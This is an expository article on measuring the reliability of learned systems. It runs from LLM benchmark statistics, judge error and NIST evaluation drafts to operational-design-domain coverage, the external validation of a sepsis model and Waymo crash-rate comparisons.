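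If a user's work includes a third type of task that neither set contains, reweighting cannot make up for the missing results.

### What HIP-LLM adds to the weighted average

The two scores come from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Their method, HIP-LLM, starts from the same weights but defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, a much harder standard to meet than accuracy. If the accuracies above were exact and the tasks independent, the first user would have a 17% chance of completing ten tasks without a failure, and the second less than 1%.

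The accuracies are not exact, so HIP-LLM uses Bayesian statistics to carry their uncertainty into the forecast. It arranges tasks in a hierarchy. It treats broad domains such as law and coding as independent, but within a domain, results on one kind of task count as some evidence about another. For instance, good results in Python would raise an assessor's confidence in the same model's C++, which helps when there are few C++ tests. The assessor can then calculate reliability for a Python developer, for programmers in general or for all users together, using weights at each level.

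A Bayesian assessor also needs a prior, and people can reasonably disagree about it. HIP-LLM therefore uses a set of priors and reports the range of results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten. Suppose one assessor's prior is equivalent to having already seen two heads, and another's to having already seen two tails. After the ten flips, the first would put the chance of heads at 42% and the second at 25%. After 300 heads in 1,000 flips, both would put it at about 30%. A wide range suggests that the conclusion depends more on the choice of prior than on the test results.

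Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare their method, HIP-LLM, with two earlier statistical approaches to language-model evaluation, both of which implicitly assume that the benchmark already represents the operational profile. HIP-LLM makes the profile explicit, but someone still has to measure it. The method also assumes that each task starts in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones. This assumption suits most benchmarks and some simple services, but not an agent that works through a long job, where a mistake in one step can spoil the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude such uses.

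### Errors that more questions cannot fix

All these calculations assume that each recorded success or failure is real and relevant. If that assumption is wrong, a larger benchmark narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

Some answer keys contain errors. If 2% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect system would score about 98%, and nobody could use the benchmark to show a failure rate below 1%. A system that scored 100% would have reproduced the errors, which is a good reason to suspect that the key was in its training data. Such errors distort measurements of how well a system predicts its own failures even more. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents do customer-service tasks. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the task's listed answer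 is wrong. When the Princeton researchers kept only tasks that had passed a check for such errors, almost all agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

Test questions can also end up in the training data, which evaluators call contamination. Suppose a model has seen 300 of 1,000 questions and answers those 300 correctly, but gets only 70% of the others right. It scores 79%, nine points above its accuracy on new questions. A model that can search the web during the test may also find the answers there. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially important for this reason.

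The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. NIST began a programme for this in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. It tests models on original data sets from researchers, without showing developers the data. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests, also withheld the 600 questions of a chemistry benchmark it developed with NIST. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive explains that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. However, outsiders can't check a hidden answer key for mistakes.

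Where answers are free text, evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Zhao notes that such judges can favour an answer because of its position, because it is long, or because it resembles their own writing. Random mistakes matter too, especially when failures are rare. If a judge overlooks a share m of real failures and wrongly fails a share a of good answers, then a true failure rate f appears as

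r = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a

If the judge misses 10% of failures (m) and marks 2% of successes as failures (a), a true failure rate of 5% appears as 6.4%, which is tolerable. But a true rate of 0.1% appears as 2.1%, and nearly all the recorded failures are the judge's mistakes.

An evaluator who knows m and a can solve the equation for f. To estimate m and a, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing the judge with people on a representative sample of answers. These estimates have to be very precise. If the evaluator knew only that a was between 1.5% and 2.5%, the recorded 2.1% would be compatible with any true failure rate from zero to about 0.7%. Zhao points out that using several model judges is no substitute for comparison with people, because the models may agree with each other and share the same bias.

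Finally, a benchmark's tasks may not measure the ability it is named after. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested older models on adapted parts of a standard adult intelligence test, the WAIS-IV. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension, higher than 99.9% of people, but 81 for perceptual reasoning, at the 10th percentile. The other models were below the 1st percentile for perceptual reasoning. In people, these abilities tend to go together, so a psychologist can draw some conclusions about one from the other, but doing the same for these models would have given badly wrong results.

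The same problem can arise in critical uses. Medical exam questions normally include all the facts a candidate needs, but a patient may leave out the most important symptom. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot would ask about a symptom the patient left out. The International Network also warns that evaluators who automate the scoring tend to measure whatever a machine can easily score instead of the ability they care about.

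Readers can look for these faults only if the evaluator reports how the test was done, and most reports omit important details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A difference of that size could determine whether a system meets a requirement.

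### The parts of a benchmark-based claim

Zhao uses a hypothetical customer-support service to show what a complete claim would contain. A language model reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies, answers questions about bills, and can recommend passing the case to a person. It can't change accounts.

| Part of the claim | Customer-support example |
|---|---|
| Users and system | The company's customers, and one version of the service |
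| One demand | A conversation about one billing dispute, until it ends or reaches a set limit |
| Failure | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private data, or a false report that the dispute is settled |
| Operational profile | How often each kind of dispute occurs, and how customers word it |
| Judging | Rules or a model judge, calibrated on cases that experts have checked |
| Dependence | A fresh start for each conversation, with a record of shared customers and incidents |
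| Requirement | 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations fail |
| Expiry | A review date, and a list of changes that require a new assessment |

In Zhao's example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.9%. The company should not accept the service on this evidence, although the service may well be good enough.

If the conversations were independent and the judges made no mistakes, 12 failures in 667 conversations would give exactly these figures. With 26 failures in 1,450 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the bound would fall just below 2.5%. The company could get a favourable answer by roughly doubling the size of the test, provided the failure rate stayed the same. A leaderboard that shows only the score would list both tests at 98.2%, even though their bounds differ.

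Failure needs a careful definition. An accuracy score usually treats "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer alike, but a customer whose case goes to a person is much better off than one who pays the wrong bill. Zhao cites a study of several families of language models in which versions adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Whether those versions are more reliable depends on how cases passed to a person count under the claim.

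A public benchmark could contribute to such a claim. The company might use difficult disputes from τ-bench to look for faults. It could also include some of the results in its estimate if it could show how often similar disputes occur among its own customers. It would still need a sample of its own conversations to cover what the benchmark leaves out. Zhao presents this as a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested the whole method against failures in use.

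### What NIST's drafts recommend

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to Smith, it recommends that evaluators first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should then record whether a benchmark measures that directly or is only a proxy, make test conditions resemble real use, and prevent cheating. Their reports should give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

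This advice would improve most published scores, but the draft focuses on capability (what a model can do). The Princeton researchers urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective and to warn readers not to infer it from accuracy. They added that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but not for working alone.

AI 800-2 is voluntary and still a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's guide builds on AI 800-2 but doesn't cover agents or the interpretation of results, and a reliability claim about an agent would need guidance on both.

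NIST AI 200-2 is broader and covers any kind of AI system. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's objectives. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation", and a system goes through several "events", as in a decathlon. The events and measuring tools produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The support company might combine a benchmark of difficult disputes with a trial on ordinary conversations and an expert audit of the judge.

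Corporate Compliance Insights favours the order of the stages because organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk. AI 200-2 is still a draft. NIST announced it on 7 August 2026 and opened it for comment until 6 October. Since the method starts from the organisation's own objectives, the support company would have to choose the 2.5% limit itself and explain why its customers should accept it.

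## How do gaps in benchmark coverage limit a reliability claim?

A test score is evidence about the conditions the test contained. If a support company's benchmark has no refund disputes, the company can't use it to estimate how often its service gives wrong advice on refunds, however many other disputes the benchmark includes.

Coverage is the share of the relevant operating conditions, or combinations of them, that a test set contains. Suppose that a share u of the demands in use come from conditions missing from the test. If the system fails at a rate f in the tested conditions and at an unknown rate g in the others, its overall failure rate is

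(1 − u) · f + u · g

For example, if a system fails on 0.05% of demands in the conditions a benchmark covers, and 1% of use falls outside those conditions, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.05%, because the failure rate in the uncovered conditions could be anything from zero to 100%. More tests in the covered conditions would make the 0.05% estimate more precise, but they would not narrow this range. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands without assuming anything about the uncovered conditions, a tester has to cover more than 99.9% of use.

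### From an operational design domain to test conditions

Measuring coverage first requires a list of conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance show how to make one for their self-parking car. They start with the hazard that the car fails to detect an object properly. They then work out the events that would lead to an injury: an object is in the way, the detector misses it, and the car brakes too late or not at all. For each event, they look for circumstances that make it more likely. Rain, fog, snow, poor light, a low sun and high speed can all affect detection, while speed and a wet or snowy surface affect braking.

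They then divide most of these factors into ranges:

| Factor | Ranges |
|---|---|
| Rain | Three, from under 0.25 cm an hour to at least 0.77 cm |
| Fog | Five, from visibility of at least 1,610 metres to under 60 metres |
| Snow | Three, from visibility of at least 1 km to under 0.5 km |
| Surrounding light | Five, from sunlight to an overcast night |
| The car's own lighting | Two, below and above 50 lux |
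| Speed | Three, from under 31 km/h to over 60 km/h |

These ranges make 1,350 combinations. Some of them hardly ever occur, such as heavy rain with heavy snow.

Engineers can adjust the ranges after simulated drives. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a decision tree, which learns if-then rules from examples, to separate safe conditions from unsafe ones. One rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the domain in certain light and fog. But other rules allow some speeds above 57 km/h, which makes little sense for a parking car. An engineer therefore has to review the rules.

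Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, suggests that engineers keep dividing the conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same condition. If a detector misses more people at dusk than at noon, "daytime" is too broad a condition. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically, but considers a rough model better than none.

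A tester who wants a failure rate also needs to know how often each combination occurs. Nobody could maintain a table of thousands of such probabilities by hand. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify how common each value of a factor is and how the factors depend on one another, and a program calculates the probability of each combination. Ignoring the dependencies can make some combinations seem much rarer than they are. For example, if lightning and storms each occurred in 2% of hours, treating them as independent would imply that they coincide in only 0.04% of hours, but the true figure would be much higher because thunderstorms bring both.

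### Twelve million tests for six factors

Suppose the carmaker chooses six factors for its pedestrian detector: light, rain, fog, road surface, speed, and how much of the pedestrian is hidden. With four values each, these factors make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests without a failure. Doing this separately for every combination would take about 12.3 million tests.

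That figure is too low for a claim about all the combinations together, because each of the 4,096 bounds has its own 5% risk of error. To be 95% confident that all of them hold, the simplest correction requires 11,308 tests per combination, or about 46 million in total.

A good detector would also be likely to fail such a strict test. If its true failure rate were one in 2,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. Wiesbrock therefore also gives a formula for tests that allow some failures. When the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one are both 5%, the number of tests is

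n = 1.645² · [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p(1 − p))]² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the limit and p is the failure rate of a system that should pass. With a limit of one in 1,000 and a true rate of one in 2,000, n is about 31,500. The carmaker would need 129 million tests for all its combinations.

### Testing every pair of values

Engineers who test conventional software rarely try every combination. They often use a covering array, which NIST defines as a table in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. For four yes-or-no factors, there are 16 combinations, but five tests are enough to cover every pair:

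| Rain | Fog | Darkness | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In any two columns, all four combinations of "yes" and "no" appear.

The carmaker's six factors form 15 pairs. Each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 240 combinations to cover, and each test covers 15 of them. In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) found a set of 24 tests that covers all combinations for every pair among twelve four-valued factors. The carmaker can drop six of those factors, so it needs at most 24 tests. Covering all combinations of values for every group of four factors takes at most 340 tests.

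This approach suits conventional software because of what NIST calls the interaction rule. Most of the thousands of software failures NIST analyzed involved one factor or two together, and progressively fewer involved three or more. If a program crashes whenever it is dark and raining, a single test with both conditions will expose the fault.

If a learned detector misses 10% of people on dark, rainy roads, one test of that pair of conditions has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the problem. The carmaker would need 29 such tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. It could run each of its 24 tests 29 times with different images, for a total of 696, which is still a practical way to look for weaknesses.

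However, these tests don't give a failure rate. Foggy nights appear in them about as often as sunny afternoons, though people drive far less on foggy nights. Even if the 24 tests matched the operational profile, passing all of them would only show that the detector fails on fewer than 12% of demands.

### What a coverage percentage leaves out

The 24 tests cover 100% of single values and pairs, but at most 37.5% of combinations of three factors and 0.6% of the 4,096 full combinations. A report that gives "100% coverage" therefore has to state whether the figure refers to single values, pairs or larger combinations.

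Some methods combine several measures into one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for tests in simulated traffic, uses

coverage = α · (weighted average for single factors) + (1 − α) · (coverage of pairs)

If individual values and pairs are weighted equally (α = 0.5), a test set that covers every individual value but only 60% of the pairs scores 80%. The score doesn't show which pairs are missing, and a harmless gap can lower it as much as a dangerous one.

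*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that combinatorial methods still lack a systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful, so engineers choose using their knowledge of the system. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) looks for the smallest test set that covers pairs or triples of the most influential factors and both ends of each range. It also uses known orderings, for example that a slippery road is never less demanding than one with good grip. That assumption is safe for braking, but a learned detector need not follow such an order. It could make more errors in light rain than in heavy rain if its training images showed mostly downpours.

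Testers also have to include rare conditions deliberately. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts well. Testers can still use real frequencies to choose exact values within the conditions they include. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that first combines ranges, such as heavy rain and low speed, and then often draws the exact rainfall and speed from their real distributions.

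### Deriving the domain from recorded data

An expert's list can omit relationships between factors, which is why Christensen and colleagues derive the domain from recorded data. Their method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ around each recorded condition, close to 1 near that record and close to 0 far away. It combines these values into a single score for any new condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

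If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using held-back records, so that the domain wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar conditions in future.

A simpler method encloses all the records in the smallest shape without dents or holes, but that shape may include combinations of altitude and speed that no aircraft can fly. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using points from a region they had excluded from the domain. The simple shape wrongly accepted 54.7% of these points. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they gave it examples from the excluded region.

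They also tested the method on a domain whose limits they already knew, using 622,110 recorded states for the system's vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for its horizontal ones. More than 99% of the states the method accepted belonged to the domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of similar data, it accepted only 59% of the test states inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The recorded data did not cover large parts of either domain, and the 10% limit applies only to conditions like the recorded ones.

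This caution is useful, since the system has no record in those parts. But a domain derived from data shows only where the data are dense. Christensen and colleagues stress that it includes dangerous conditions if they were recorded and excludes safe conditions that were not.

### How an average hides one bad condition

Even a test set that contains a condition may have too few cases of it to affect the overall score. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained a recent object detector, YOLOv12, on a large collection of American driving images, then counted how many of the people in 10,000 other images it found.

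| Condition | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The detector found fewer than a quarter of the people in fog at dawn or dusk, but only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in such images. If it had missed all 22, the share of all people it found would have fallen by 0.02 percentage points.

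With only 22 people in fog, the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 45%, and the estimate is even less certain if some of them were in the same photograph. Still, the whole range is well below 65%. These figures don't measure how often a car would fail to stop, because they include distant and half-hidden people, and a moving car gets many chances to detect the same person.

In a hypothetical example from Wiesbrock, a train's detection system may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, although the system is 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to apply to each group separately. The number of tests needed then grows with the number of groups,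 just as it does with combinations of weather and light.

### When the conditions change

Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark for measuring performance under distribution shift. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, to ordinary photographs at five strengths. D'Amour and colleagues used these corrupted photographs in their experiment on underspecification. ImageNet-C applies only one corruption at a time, so it doesn't measure how well a network performs when fog and blur occur together.

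Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) collected more natural shifts in *WILDS*, a set of ten benchmarks in which the test data come from, for example, a different hospital, country or period than the training data. In one benchmark, the task is to detect tumours in microscope images. A standard network labelled about 93% of images correctly at the three hospitals that supplied its training data, but only about 70% at another hospital. Later methods have raised accuracy at that other hospital above 90%.

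Such progress is real, but both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. Their shifts are public, so developers can prepare for them, and a network that performs well at one new hospital may still perform poorly at the next. The *CUBICS* result shows that a much newer detector can still be weak in a rare condition, even when its training and test images come from the same collection.

### A sepsis model at a new hospital

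Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for testing a model on patients from outside its development data. A well-known example involves a model from Epic, which makes hospital record software. The model estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems.

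Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63.

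The following table shows the results when the hospital's system raised an alert at a score of 6 or more.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Among the cases it caught, 183 patients (7% of all sepsis cases) had not received antibiotics in time, and doctors had already acted in the rest.

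Epic's developers had little reason to worry about sample size with 405,000 encounters, but all the data came from other hospitals and earlier years. Part of the gap may also have come from differences in how Epic and Michigan defined sepsis and its onset. Michigan's result is similarly limited because it comes from one health system and an old version of the model. Epic later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients.

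A hospital that wants to know what share of sepsis cases such a model catches therefore has to test it locally. To estimate that share to within five percentage points, it needs up to about 385 sepsis cases. If 7% of stays involve sepsis, as in Michigan, that means about 5,500 stays, which a large hospital can collect from existing records in a few months.

### How to extend a claim beyond the original test

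Testers can often reach a conclusion about conditions that their original test set hardly covered, but each method needs an assumption.

In stratified sampling, a tester chooses how many cases to take from each condition and then reweights the results, as with the stop signs in fog. The weights must match how often each condition occurs. If 3% of the signs were in fog instead of the assumed 1%, the detector would miss about 0.7% of all signs instead of 0.3%. The cases within each condition must also be typical, so 500 images from a single foggy morning would not be enough.

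Testers can also use importance sampling in a simulator. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles in real traffic, and a simulator makes this happen once every ten miles. Each crash after such a manoeuvre then counts as one thousandth of a crash. Five such crashes in 1,000 simulated miles would suggest a real rate of five per million miles. If drivers cut in ten times as often as the tester believed, the estimate would be ten times too low.

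In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a traffic simulator that uses this idea, and they put the speed-up at 1,000 to 100,000 times. They tested the planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes and estimated one crash every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate they give for human drivers.

The estimate depends on how closely the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave like real ones. Sun and colleagues based the simulated behaviour on recorded traffic and adjusted the accident rate to match crash statistics. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimate excludes perception errors and can't show, for example, how the system would perform in fog.

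### Condition-specific estimates with CUBICS

*CUBICS* is also the name of the method that Herd and colleagues propose for combining evidence from many conditions. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as foggy and dark, and count successes and failures separately in each. If the system has succeeded r times and failed s times, and the assessor starts with no preference either way, then

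estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

For people in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate is 6/24, or 25%, with an uncertainty of 8%. For clear daytime images, the uncertainty is 0.05%. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A plain success rate would be 0%, whereas *CUBICS* gives 33% with an uncertainty of 67%. Most of that estimate comes from the starting assumption, so an engineer should treat it as a sign that more data is needed.

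The method then weights the situations by how often they occur. For people, the combined estimate is still 65.3%, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of pooling all the images, because it includes doubt about the rare situations and how often they occur. Engineers can use the separate estimates to decide where to collect more images, or in what weather the car should not drive itself.

Sometimes the system can't determine which situation it is in. If it assigns an 80% probability to fog and 20% to clear weather, *CUBICS* counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 in clear weather. Systematic labelling mistakes are more harmful than this uncertainty. If staff had wrongly labelled 1% of the people in clear daytime images as being in fog at dawn or dusk, the share of people detected in that fog would have appeared to be about 50% instead of 23%.

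*CUBICS*, much like Wiesbrock's rule for dividing conditions, assumes that the failure rate within each situation is constant. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, for example if the detector is worse at detecting people in dark clothes at night. Their method also counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one right in front of the car. With dozens of factors, most situations would have hardly any data. The combined estimate leaves out any situation that nobody has defined.

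### Conditions nobody listed

Some failures come from a sequence of events that a list of conditions would probably omit. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, another driver cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked to a stop. The other driver moved on, but the Autoware car accelerated so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. A test that ended when the car stopped safely would have counted the run as a success.

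Testers can search for such cases by making test conditions harder. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests where failures seem most likely or most serious, for instance by adding errors to the inputs or combining bad weather with faulty equipment. This can reveal new kinds of failure but, like any search for faults, it doesn't show how common they are in use.

Testers can sometimes estimate how much is still missing from a list of situations. I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If m kinds of situation have each occurred exactly once in n drives, the chance that the next drive brings a new kind is about m/n. With 40 such situations in 20,000 drives, the chance is about one in 500.

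That figure can serve as the untested share u in the formula at the start. If one drive in 500 involves a new situation, the carmaker can't claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 drives without evidence about how the car handles such situations. The rule assumes that future drives resemble past ones and that staff recognise new situations. If they file a person carrying a mattress under "pedestrian, clear weather", the rule will underestimate the untested share.

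### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system can also reduce the risk from untested conditions by detecting them and switching to something safer. If 1% of demands fall in untested conditions and a monitor catches 90% of those, only 0.1% of demands reach the learned component without test evidence. The other 0.9% go to a person or a backup, whose failures also count against the reliability of the whole system.

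Christensen and colleagues suggest using their score to warn the crew before an aircraft reaches the limit of the domain. This is possible because the score falls gradually as the aircraft moves away from recorded conditions. But a threshold that excludes 10% of normal conditions would set off false alarms in those conditions. Lowering the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more unfamiliar conditions pass without a warning.

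Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it would flag 90 unfamiliar ones and 999 familiar ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. A hospital might accept this if an alarm only sends an image to a radiologist, but a car that braked at every alarm would be dangerous.

A monitor can also respond only to what it measures. One that measures rain, fog and light would not flag a person carrying a mattress on a sunny day. Another neural network could examine the image itself, but engineers would then have a second learned component to validate. Christensen and colleagues left such networks out of their comparison for this reason.

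### Monitoring for drift

Conditions can also change gradually after release, which engineers call drift. Pan and colleagues divide checks for drift into those on inputs and those on outputs. A hospital could compare the brightness and contrast of this month's X-rays with those in the acceptance test. This needs no diagnoses, so it can reveal a changed scanner setting on the first day, but the change may be harmless. The hospital could also track how often radiologists disagree with the classifier, which is a more direct measure of its reliability but takes longer.

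Output checks can reveal problems that input checks miss. The images may look the same while the error rate rises, perhaps because doctors have started to treat smaller collapses and now expect the classifier to find them. The hospital can also regularly rerun a fixed set of test images, and any difference in the answers would suggest that the vendor has changed something.

The hospital sees about 17 collapsed lungs a month, and its classifier normally misses 3% of them. If the miss rate rose to 10%, how quickly could the hospital notice?

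| Alarm rule | False alarms at 3% | Average time to notice a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more misses in a month | About one a year | Two months |
| Three or more misses in a month | About one in six years | Four months |

Pan and colleagues recommend choosing a method by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from noticing a problem late. The hospital should prefer the first rule, because a false alarm takes only a few hours to investigate, while a delay could harm patients. The hospital could also use a sequential test, which adds up evidence across months instead of starting again each time. *CUBICS* needs a similar adjustment for drift, because it gives old results the same weight as new ones.

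### When to validate again

Different changes affect different parts of the evidence, so the hospital doesn't have to repeat everything each time.

| Change | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the classifier | Repeat the acceptance test |
| The hospital buys a new scanner model | Test images from that scanner |
| A new intensive care ward changes the mix of patients | Recalculate the miss rate with the new mix, and add cases where there are too few |
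| The number of misses triggers an alarm | Find the cause, then retest the affected conditions |
| Staff start to use the queue to decide which images can wait overnight | Analyse the hazards again and validate the classifier for the new use |
| The review date arrives without an alarm | Test a new sample, since monthly checks can miss a small decline |

The hospital should agree on these triggers before it starts using the classifier. Otherwise, staff who have come to depend on it may be tempted to explain away each warning.

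Systems that continue to learn in use are more difficult. Pan and colleagues would treat each retained change as a repair that needs its own version number and a new round of testing. If a system updated itself every night, its operator would have to repeat the tests nightly or hold back the updates and test them together.

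## What have driverless cars shown about reliability in use?

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles in American cities to show how a learned system performs in ordinary use. People usually compare them with human drivers. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it matched human drivers.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

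Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as one demand, so the usual bound for a test without failures applies. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

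Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If H is the human rate and λ the cars' true rate, the number of miles is

n = λ · [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level, and the 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement that really exists.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
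| 20% better than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance the cars must drive rises to 215 billion miles to show a 5% reduction in deaths. Larger reductions take less driving to show, and an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles if the cars prevented 80% of deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they sell a car. They also warned that the human death rate used for comparison changes over time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

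*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, objects that the calculation treats mileage as the only thing known about a car. It favors asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, as in conservative Bayesian inference. But it concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

### Waymo's record on city streets

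Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now drives more than four million miles a week without a human driver. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo because its competitors publish little or nothing about their mileage.

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. They took the human rate from police crash records and state mileage figures for the areas where Waymo operates, and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% interval: 87% to 99%). It had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

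Waymo has since extended the analysis to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crash counts in the next table are calculated from the company's percentages, and the intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
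| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These figures count every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes for Waymo against 169 expected from human drivers.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human drivers' cars, and that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Waymo's cars brake abruptly and other drivers run into them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund.

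### Is a conclusion about deaths possible?

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports that companies had to file with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. For later crashes, Waymo does not report deaths separately but includes them in the category "serious injury or worse", so at most three of the crashes it classified through June 2026 were fatal. This figure excludes crashes on freeways and those for which Waymo could not obtain a police report.

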